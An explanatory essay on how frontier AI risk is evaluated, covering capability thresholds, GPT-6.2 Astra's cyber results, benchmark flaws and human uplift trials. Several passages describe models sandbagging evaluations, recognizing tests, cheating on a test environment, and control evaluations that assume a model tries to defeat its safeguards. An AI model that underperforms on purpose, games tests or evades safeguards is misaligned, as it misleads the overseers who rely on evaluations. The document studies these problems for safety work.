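The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to write a safety framework, assess each model's risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and send the EU's AI Office a report before putting the model on the market. They also agree to report serious incidents. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that their model has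 not yet reached. They may add other measures to the tiers, such as a model's propensities or an estimate of the risk.

The code also calls for an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. It therefore covers both levels of evidence, although the tiers require only the capability measure. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the same sequence of identifying risks, analyzing them and deciding whether to accept them.

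### Ability or added harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026) distinguishes capability thresholds like OpenAI's from outcome thresholds like Google DeepMind's. An outcome threshold is a trigger stated as an amount of added harm or risk. A model can cross a capability threshold and stay below an outcome threshold, because added harm also depends on who would use the capability, what they could already do, and how well their targets can defend themselves.

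Suppose a new model can break into well-protected networks without help, and 40 criminal groups would use it if they could. Without the model, each group has a 0.1% chance per year of pulling off an attack that does $1 billion of damage. With it, the chance is 0.6%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

added expected harm = 40 × (0.006 − 0.001) × $1 billion = $200 million a year

Now suppose another company has already released an equally capable model that anyone can download. The groups' chance of success is already 0.6% before the new model is released, so the new model does not raise it. The new model's ability is the same in both cases, so applying a capability threshold produces the same result, but applying an outcome threshold may not.

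Whether a model reaches a capability level depends much more on the baseline it is compared with than on its safeguards. Google DeepMind defines its levels as if no safeguards were in place, so refusing harmful requests doesn't keep a model below a level. OpenAI measures help with biological threats against the tools available in 2021, so a model rated High keeps that rating even if every rival now offers the same help. A developer that counts only added harm could reasonably compare its model with today's rivals instead.

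Outcome thresholds are closer to what people care about, and they could also catch a mediocre model that does great damage because a hundred million people use it. But applying one requires estimates like the 40 groups and the 0.6%, and nobody has good data for them. The developer making the estimates also has a commercial interest in a low result. If five companies release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can say its model adds almost no risk beyond the other four.

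OpenAI's framework has a limited version of this problem. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

In practice the two approaches are more similar than their wording suggests. Google DeepMind can't observe expected harm before release, so it also tests ability and then judges what the results would mean. But OpenAI judges harm mostly when it writes the threshold, years before some of the models exist, whereas a developer using an outcome threshold makes more of that judgment separately for each model.

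### Why act on ability

The best argument for capability triggers is that they can work before anyone gets hurt. A trigger based on realized harm works only after someone has been hurt, and the first pandemic or attack on a power grid could be a catastrophe. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that past releases are an important source of information, but adds that significant safeguards may be needed against "harms that have never been realized".

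A test result is also easier to attribute to a particular model than actual harm is. If frauds rise by a fifth next year, investigators will struggle to say how much of the rise came from AI, let alone from which company's model. A developer that runs a hacking test knows which model it tested, with which tools, and with which safeguards switched off. Other testers can repeat the test and run it on the next version under the same conditions. This makes it much easier to hold the developer to a rule it published in advance than if the rule depended on disputed estimates of damage.

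A model can be dangerous before its release, however, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. A developer that wants early evidence has to contain the model well enough to test it safely.

### GPT-6.2 Astra from score to decision

OpenAI's case that Astra was Critical began with ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. The benchmark was no longer informative because Astra scored 100%, and OpenAI suspected that some answers had leaked into the model's training data. The company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had Astra target a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

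An outside evaluator also found improvement, though less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on its hard challenges, which use real software and hardware, rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" group. A model can therefore be Critical on OpenAI's scale and still fail most of a difficult test, which is one reason OpenAI has people decide the rating instead of relying on a single score.

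OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, along with a *Safety overview* (2026). An improved version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on November 17 and was also rated Critical for cybersecurity. EconoTimes reports that it was rated High in OpenAI's other two categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, lists the tests that informed each determination in separate sections from "additional informational assessments".

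The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided an outside check. It builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can take them over without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the earlier networks. That network was small and weakly defended, and the testers had planted a way in. The institute reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

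The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on a much harder network. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, without planting a way in. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a company network whose design had been through a security review. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and the rating of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

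| Model | OpenAI's cyber rating | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Luck does not plausibly explain 12 successes in 12 runs. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12. The test also splits the three models the same way OpenAI's ratings do, although the institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

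The institute concluded that the results support the Critical rating. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the results bear on the second route to Critical, in which a model is given a general goal and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. There is a good case that the kind of attack was new, because the models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

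Whether the target was "hardened" is more open to dispute. Zero Energy had automated defenses but no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A skeptic could call the network only "reasonably hardened," the wording of OpenAI's High threshold, and the framework doesn't define the boundary between the two. But the rating also rests on OpenAI's own tests, which found new flaws in real, well-protected software. Together, the evidence makes Critical a reasonable rating, and wrongly choosing Critical would be safer than wrongly choosing High.

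The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, days before its release, and published the results on December 1. By then, OpenAI had already launched the model with tighter limits on higher-risk cyber help, so the published report confirmed that decision rather than triggering it. A more permissive version is available only to approved security users, whom OpenAI continues to monitor.

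OpenAI acknowledged before the first Astra release that these limits would also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, responded to the results by telling organizations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

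## What a capability score can and cannot show

OpenAI rated Astra Critical largely because of its test scores, which can be wrong in either direction. If a score is too low, the developer underestimates the risk and may choose weak safeguards, and if it is too high, the developer may block useful work for no reason.

### Errors that understate risk

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a hacking benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

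Barnett and Thiergart treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test network shows that it can, but if it fails, someone with better tools might still get it to succeed. They argue that no amount of testing can set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have found everything a model can do. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish their scores as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them, so that others know what the testers didn't try.

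The number of attempts matters too, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model's true success rate against some network is 5%. It would have a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, and the testers might conclude that it can't break in. An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting in. Both figures assume independent attempts, but real attempts are not fully independent, since a model may keep failing for the same reason. Repetition also helps most when the attacker can easily check the result, and an exploit is much easier to check than a pathogen.

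Letting a model compute for longer before it answers has a similar effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that testers may allow less computing, fewer attempts and weaker tools than later users will have. A score can therefore become too low even if nobody changes the model.

A model can also lower its own score. In experiments, models have done worse on evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a model could recognize a hacking test and deliberately do badly, leading its developer to choose inadequate security. Further training can bring out a hidden ability if humans can supply examples of good solutions, which they cannot do for attacks that no human has thought of.

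Recognizing a test probably distorts measures of a model's propensities as well. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test will look safer than it is. A model could also look more dangerous than it is if it attacks a simulated company because it believes the company is not real.

### Errors that overstate risk

Leaked test questions raise scores. Bengio and colleagues report that many models may have been trained on questions that evaluators later use, and that most developers don't track or disclose this. Leaks also undermine the argument that a score is a lower bound on what a model can do. Reproducing a published exploit from memory doesn't show that a model could write one for a new flaw, which is why OpenAI tested Astra on more recently disclosed flaws.

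Models can also gain points by exploiting loopholes in a test. In the Hugging Face intrusion, any points the models gained by cheating would overstate how well they could solve the assigned problems. But the break-in was better evidence of dangerous hacking ability than a high score would have been.

Narrow tasks and lenient grading have the same effect as leaks. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which an AI agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human work before a real project could use it. A grader that only runs the code would not detect the work that remained. The error is probably smaller for exploits than for ordinary software, since criminals care little about documentation and formatting.

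Grading is even harder when a test has no objectively right answer. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five benchmarks that measure whether models comply with harmful requests. They separated each benchmark's questions from its automatic grader and tried every combination on 13 open models. All five graders marked the same answers. The results for one set of questions, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, varied enormously:

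| Benchmark that supplied the grader | What the grader looks for | Answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | about 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that breaks usage policies | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

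Across all the combinations, changing the grader affected the results more than changing the questions did. This was true of 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison only suggestive because their sample was small.

An inflated capability score overstates the risk of misuse, because criminals would get less from the model than the score implies. It also understates the risk of accidents, because people may trust the model with work it can't do reliably. Bengio and colleagues cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions.

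### "Failed the test, therefore safe"

For several years, developers mostly used low scores as evidence that a model was safe to release. The more often a dangerous model would also score low, the weaker this evidence is.

Suppose that one in five new models could give a novice real help with a weapon. Also suppose that 90% of these dangerous models succeed on a biology test, while 90% of harmless models fail it. A model that fails then has only a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. But if weak elicitation means that only half of the dangerous models succeed, a failing model has a 12% chance of being dangerous. (All of these numbers are invented.)

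Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions behind the inference from failure to safety. For an existing model, there are three:

1. The testers have considered every route by which the model could cause harm.
2. A model that can't do the test tasks can't do the dangerous task either, for example by taking a different path to it.
3. The testers have elicited the model's relevant abilities.

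Developers who want to show that their next model will also be safe have to make further assumptions. One is that precursor abilities will appear far enough before the dangerous one for someone to notice and act. Another is that developers are tracking everything that improves their models, including algorithms, data and computing power, and can forecast what those improvements will produce. Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to stop development where the justification was inadequate.

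Models from 2025 and 2026 have broken some of the assumptions and weakened others. The Hugging Face intrusion showed that a test environment can itself be a route to harm. The second assumption looks doubtful because models excel at some difficult tasks and fail at easier ones, a pattern Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". Failing an easy substitute is therefore weak evidence that a model would fail the real task. Sandbagging and test recognition undermine the third assumption. The forecasting assumption that tracking training computation is enough clearly no longer holds, because models now also improve by computing for longer when they answer.

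The assumption about precursors has held up better, at least in cybersecurity. A model took over one of the AI Security Institute's easier networks before Astra defeated Zero Energy, though only by months.

The inference is easier to defend for misuse than for a model acting on its own. For misuse, testers only have to find everything that criminals could get the model to do, and they can have advantages such as a version without safety training. They lose much of that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody steals them. For a misaligned model, they would need to find abilities that the model might use better than any human tester could. Even so, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the limits of evaluations in general create uncertainty without showing that a hidden dangerous ability exists.

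### Saturation

The argument from failure also requires models to keep failing. Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how quickly those failures were ending. Models reached human-level performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a web search can't easily answer, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on its task of correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

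A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart or rules anything out. In the invented example above, suppose that models improve until 99% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the harmless ones succeed on the biology test. A model that succeeds then has a 21% chance of being dangerous, barely above the 20% the developer assumed before testing, so the result neither establishes danger nor rules it out. A model can know more biology than an expert and still be unable to guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. Researchers have to test that ability with human participants.

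Developers can respond with a harder test, as OpenAI did for Astra, but models may soon saturate that one too. Or they can stop arguing that the model is incapable and test whether its safeguards work. Buck Shlegeris, whose organization Redwood Research develops "control evaluations", compared the approach to bank security. A bank assumes that some tellers are dishonest and makes theft difficult for all of them. In a control evaluation, evaluators likewise assume that the model is trying to defeat its safeguards, and measure whether it could succeed.

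Shlegeris told Transformer that arguments that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities would fail within a year. The extra safeguards that several companies added in 2025 showed that he was about right for biology.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

Even a precise, unsaturated test can measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) checked the construct validity of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Four of its datasets seem to measure how reliably models refuse harmful requests. Three were saturated, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so only the fourth, HarmBench, still separated the 81 models.

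Stewart and colleagues found that a statistical model with three underlying traits predicted HarmBench results clearly better than a model with one, which suggests that the benchmark does not measure a single tendency to refuse. The three traits corresponded to direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright results differed most from the others, probably because reciting a protected text depends mostly on whether the language model memorized it in training.

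Of the 398 questions in the analysis, 100 concern copyright. A model that recites every protected text but refuses every other harmful request would score 75%. A model that recites none of the texts but complies with 100 of the other 298 requests would get the same overall score, even though it would help with a third of the requests about subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons.

The problem extends beyond HarmBench. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks supposedly measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model.

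Tests can also measure whether a model recognizes danger, but the developer needs to know how it will act. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that in several benchmarks, agents recognized an action as unsafe and took it anyway.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. They find ways to raise the number without improving what it was supposed to measure.

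R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe, shows how easy this can be. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that this program would beat five of the 21 models they scored. A developer that trained a model to maximize F1 could therefore get a respectable score by making it label everything unsafe.

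The direction of the error depends on what the developer wants. Developers want high scores on safety benchmarks, and optimizing for those scores tends to make them understate risk. On tests of dangerous abilities, a low score lets developers avoid costly safeguards, which gives them a reason not to try hard to elicit those abilities. But they also advertise their models' coding and science scores, and training for those benchmarks can make a model look more capable than it is.

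Safety scores sometimes rise just because models become more capable. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. A company could therefore present a more capable model as safer without having done any safety work.

Newer evidence is more mixed. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks. On one of these, R-Judge, a score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A score that counts only how often a model recognizes safe records had a correlation of 0.16. How closely a safety score tracks capability can therefore depend on the scoring rule, even when the questions and answers are the same.

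Capability can also make a model look less safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails looks safer than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but it is a small model with one of the lowest science scores in the group, so it may have looked safe partly because it was less capable.

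### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how models perform in tests and in real use. They report that controlled tests often overestimate practical usefulness, but also that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Some harms don't show up in ordinary benchmarks. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

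Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability results "alone cannot express risk", however good the tests are. Developers have little guidance on how to use test results in a wider estimate of risk. Most tests also examine one model by itself, while real systems may involve several models and many people. More realistic tests are slow and expensive, and some could create security risks.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. They describe many scores as proxies for proxies, because a benchmark first reduces an idea such as toxicity to a set of prompts, then reduces the model's responses to a number. Halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users, because nobody has established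 how the two are related.

### Rankings and trends

A flawed score can still be useful for comparing models if its errors are about the same for each one. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too low still shows who is heavier and who is gaining weight.

There is good evidence that scores can rank models by general ability. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, whether they are meant to measure knowledge or reasoning. This agreement supports broad claims that one model is stronger than another. But it also means that a high score on one of these tests may be weak evidence of the particular ability the test is named for.

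Broad rankings also miss some specific abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks into one scale, but *R³-Bench* (2026) found that it did not predict how well models divide a limited budget among several problems. Models with nearly equal index scores differed in this skill about as much as models whose scores were further apart. The comparison covered only a few models, but a threat model that depends on a particular skill needs a test of that skill.

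Safety rankings are most reliable at the extremes. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the safest model stayed among the three safest under every combination of questions and grader used for ranking. Two models whose refusals had been removed stayed among the four least safe. Models in the middle moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. A regulator could use such a benchmark to spot a model with almost no safeguards, but not to choose between two ordinary competitors.

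Trends need more care because the errors change over time. Better tools exaggerate newer models' improvement if nobody retests the older ones. Leaked questions also push later scores up, while scores may fall as models more often recognize that they are being tested. Testers can reduce these errors by running old and new models on the same fresh tasks with the same tools and computing budget. The AI Security Institute's results on Zero Energy are therefore better evidence of progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models than scores from separate tests would be.

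## Trials of what people achieve with AI help

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with a model's help. It is one step closer to measuring harm than a capability score, because even a well-designed test of the model alone leaves out the person who would use it.

Researchers borrowed the method from medicine. They recruit people and assign them at random to two groups. One gets an AI model, and the other, the control group, gets only what people had before, usually the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The researchers also decide in advance what counts as success, which stops them from choosing whichever measure turns out to look best. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose summarizing the result as a ratio:

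uplift = success rate with AI / success rate without AI

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people succeeded five times as often with it. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability, but in a small trial it could be luck. If 1% of people could do a task unaided, a control group of 76 would have a 47% chance of including none of them.

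Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safe tasks that need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend first checking that results on a safe task predict results on other tasks like it. They also recommend testing the AI model alone to see whether the person adds anything.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Most of them work at Active Site, a research nonprofit. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were low-risk, and participants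 had to work out how to do each task.

All participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The outcome Hong and colleagues registered in advance was completion of all three "core" tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the AI group about 76% of the time.

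The trial had too few successes to show whether the models helped. There were nine in total, and two more in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and also with AI more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, far more than actually did. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' forecasts of 12% and 27% were also too high. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds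 of success.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest designing trials around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give fivefold uplift as an example. The top of Hong and colleagues' interval is well below fivefold, which is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make the average novice five times as likely to succeed. But a doubling could still matter a great deal, because it would double the expected harm if the number of attempts and everything else stayed the same.

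The separate tasks showed more signs of a benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has completed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allows for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

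Another analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. Small gains on each task could still compound, since raising the chance of success on each of three independent tasks by a quarter would nearly double the chance of completing all three (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

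The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and were given materials that a real attacker would find much harder to obtain. But they couldn't ask another person for help, and many made limited use of the models. 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

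### Why computer tasks gave a different result

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much larger benefit. The team, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, gave 57 novices biology problems from eight benchmarks. Participants worked entirely on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks.

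Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, so the description somewhat overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Experts working without AI, who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, scored 22.2%.

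The two studies' results likely differed because a model could do much of the computer work itself, while in the laboratory somebody still had to carry out the advice by hand. On several of the computer benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than novices did with their help, so a novice could often have done better by copying the model's answer. Better models don't explain the difference, because participants in both studies used many of the same models.

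Zhang and colleagues also scored success differently, giving credit for each problem, whereas in the laboratory trial failing any of the three core tasks counted as failing overall. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues was less strictly random too, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. But the gap in accuracy seems too large and consistent for this alternation to be the main reason.

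On the one benchmark where AI brought no benefit, novices without AI scored slightly higher, at 58% against 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and they suspect that AI would have helped more if participants had needed to find the paper themselves. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may have come from AI helping people find information rather than understand it.

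The distinction between computer work and manual skill does not fully explain the results of the laboratory trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. One core task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 31 made their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked. Models had often given them wrong advice. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded.

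Among people who got the planning right, 41% succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole AI group. The 41% figure probably overstates how well the others would have done with a better plan, because people who notice bad advice may also be more careful at the bench. But it weakens the case that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

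In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that society shouldn't rely on people's inexperience in the laboratory for protection. The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. Yet about 93% of that group failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with the equipment provided.

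### Trials of written plans

In two trials published since the middle of 2026, people wrote plans, which is much easier to organize than laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unnamed model before its release. They used 527 plans or pairs of plans by non-experts for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts scored the plans without knowing whether the writer had used AI.

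The results show that capability and uplift can differ widely. In all four domains, enough of the AI-assisted plans contained expert-level instruction to pass Gupta and colleagues' threshold. But they found "material uplift" in only the radiological domain, meaning that the model improved the plans enough beyond what people managed with a search engine. A developer who looked only at the quality of the model's instructions would have flagged a risk in all four domains.

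The test for material uplift was strict, however. An improvement had to equal at least 10% of the scoring scale and be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It also had to appear both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks, and that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. People may therefore have gained some real benefit from AI in the three domains without material uplift. In response to the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

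Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which the control group also used an AI model. Novices wrote plans with either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This comparison measures what Beam would add to the AI help that people can already get, but not how much either model helps beyond what the internet provides. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small for that to be reassuring. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

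Earlier studies of written plans also found little benefit from AI help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that an OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 people showed at most a mild benefit that was not significant, and that an exercise by the research organization RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The models tested are now far out of date.

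### Experienced programmers

Software development offers a useful comparison because researchers can observe people doing their real work instead of a safe substitute. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on large open-source projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomized the tasks rather than the people, using a simulated coin flip to decide whether the programmers could use AI for each one.

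Models were already doing well on coding benchmarks, and the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Instead, they took 19% longer with it. Even afterward, they believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

Becker and colleagues point out that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, need little background knowledge and are graded automatically. The projects in the trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes. The programmers also had years of experience with these projects, so a model could help them less than it would help a newcomer. The result is therefore weak evidence about other programmers, and Becker and colleagues warn that better models might soon reverse it even in the same setting.

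Newer AI tools seem to help programmers more than those in METR's first trial did. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can program on their own. It covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

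METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Lower pay than in the first trial probably made this worse. Some participants also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

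This problem affects uplift trials in general. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so the trial loses the cases in which the tool helps most. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which the researchers choose the tasks. It also ran a survey in May 2026, but the first trial had already shown that people find it hard to estimate their own gains.

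### Cost and timing

Luca Righetti of METR, a senior author of the laboratory trial, has written about the lessons from running it. He thinks the main barrier to more trials is finding people who can run them well. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. By his figures, that is comparable to the cost of a good biology benchmark, since LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test an estimated $0.4 million. Benchmarks are cheaper to reuse, but models have surpassed experts on most of them.

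Time is the harder constraint. AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Published results therefore describe older models, as the dates below show.

| Trial | Models | Results published |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, first trial | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | July 2025 |
| Programmers, second trial | Tools from August 2025 onward, including Claude Code and Codex | February 2026 |
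| Novices in the laboratory | Mainly Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-series models; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | February 2026 |
| Novices on computer tasks | Mainly o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 | February 2026 |
| Written plans, four kinds of weapon | One unnamed model before release | July 2026 |
| Written plans, Beam | Early version of Beam, compared with Kimi K3 | November 2026 |

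Righetti proposes running large trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, to check what benchmark scores mean for real people. Developers would continue to test every model with benchmarks. Most of the cost of a trial is fixed, so testing several models together would add little to it.

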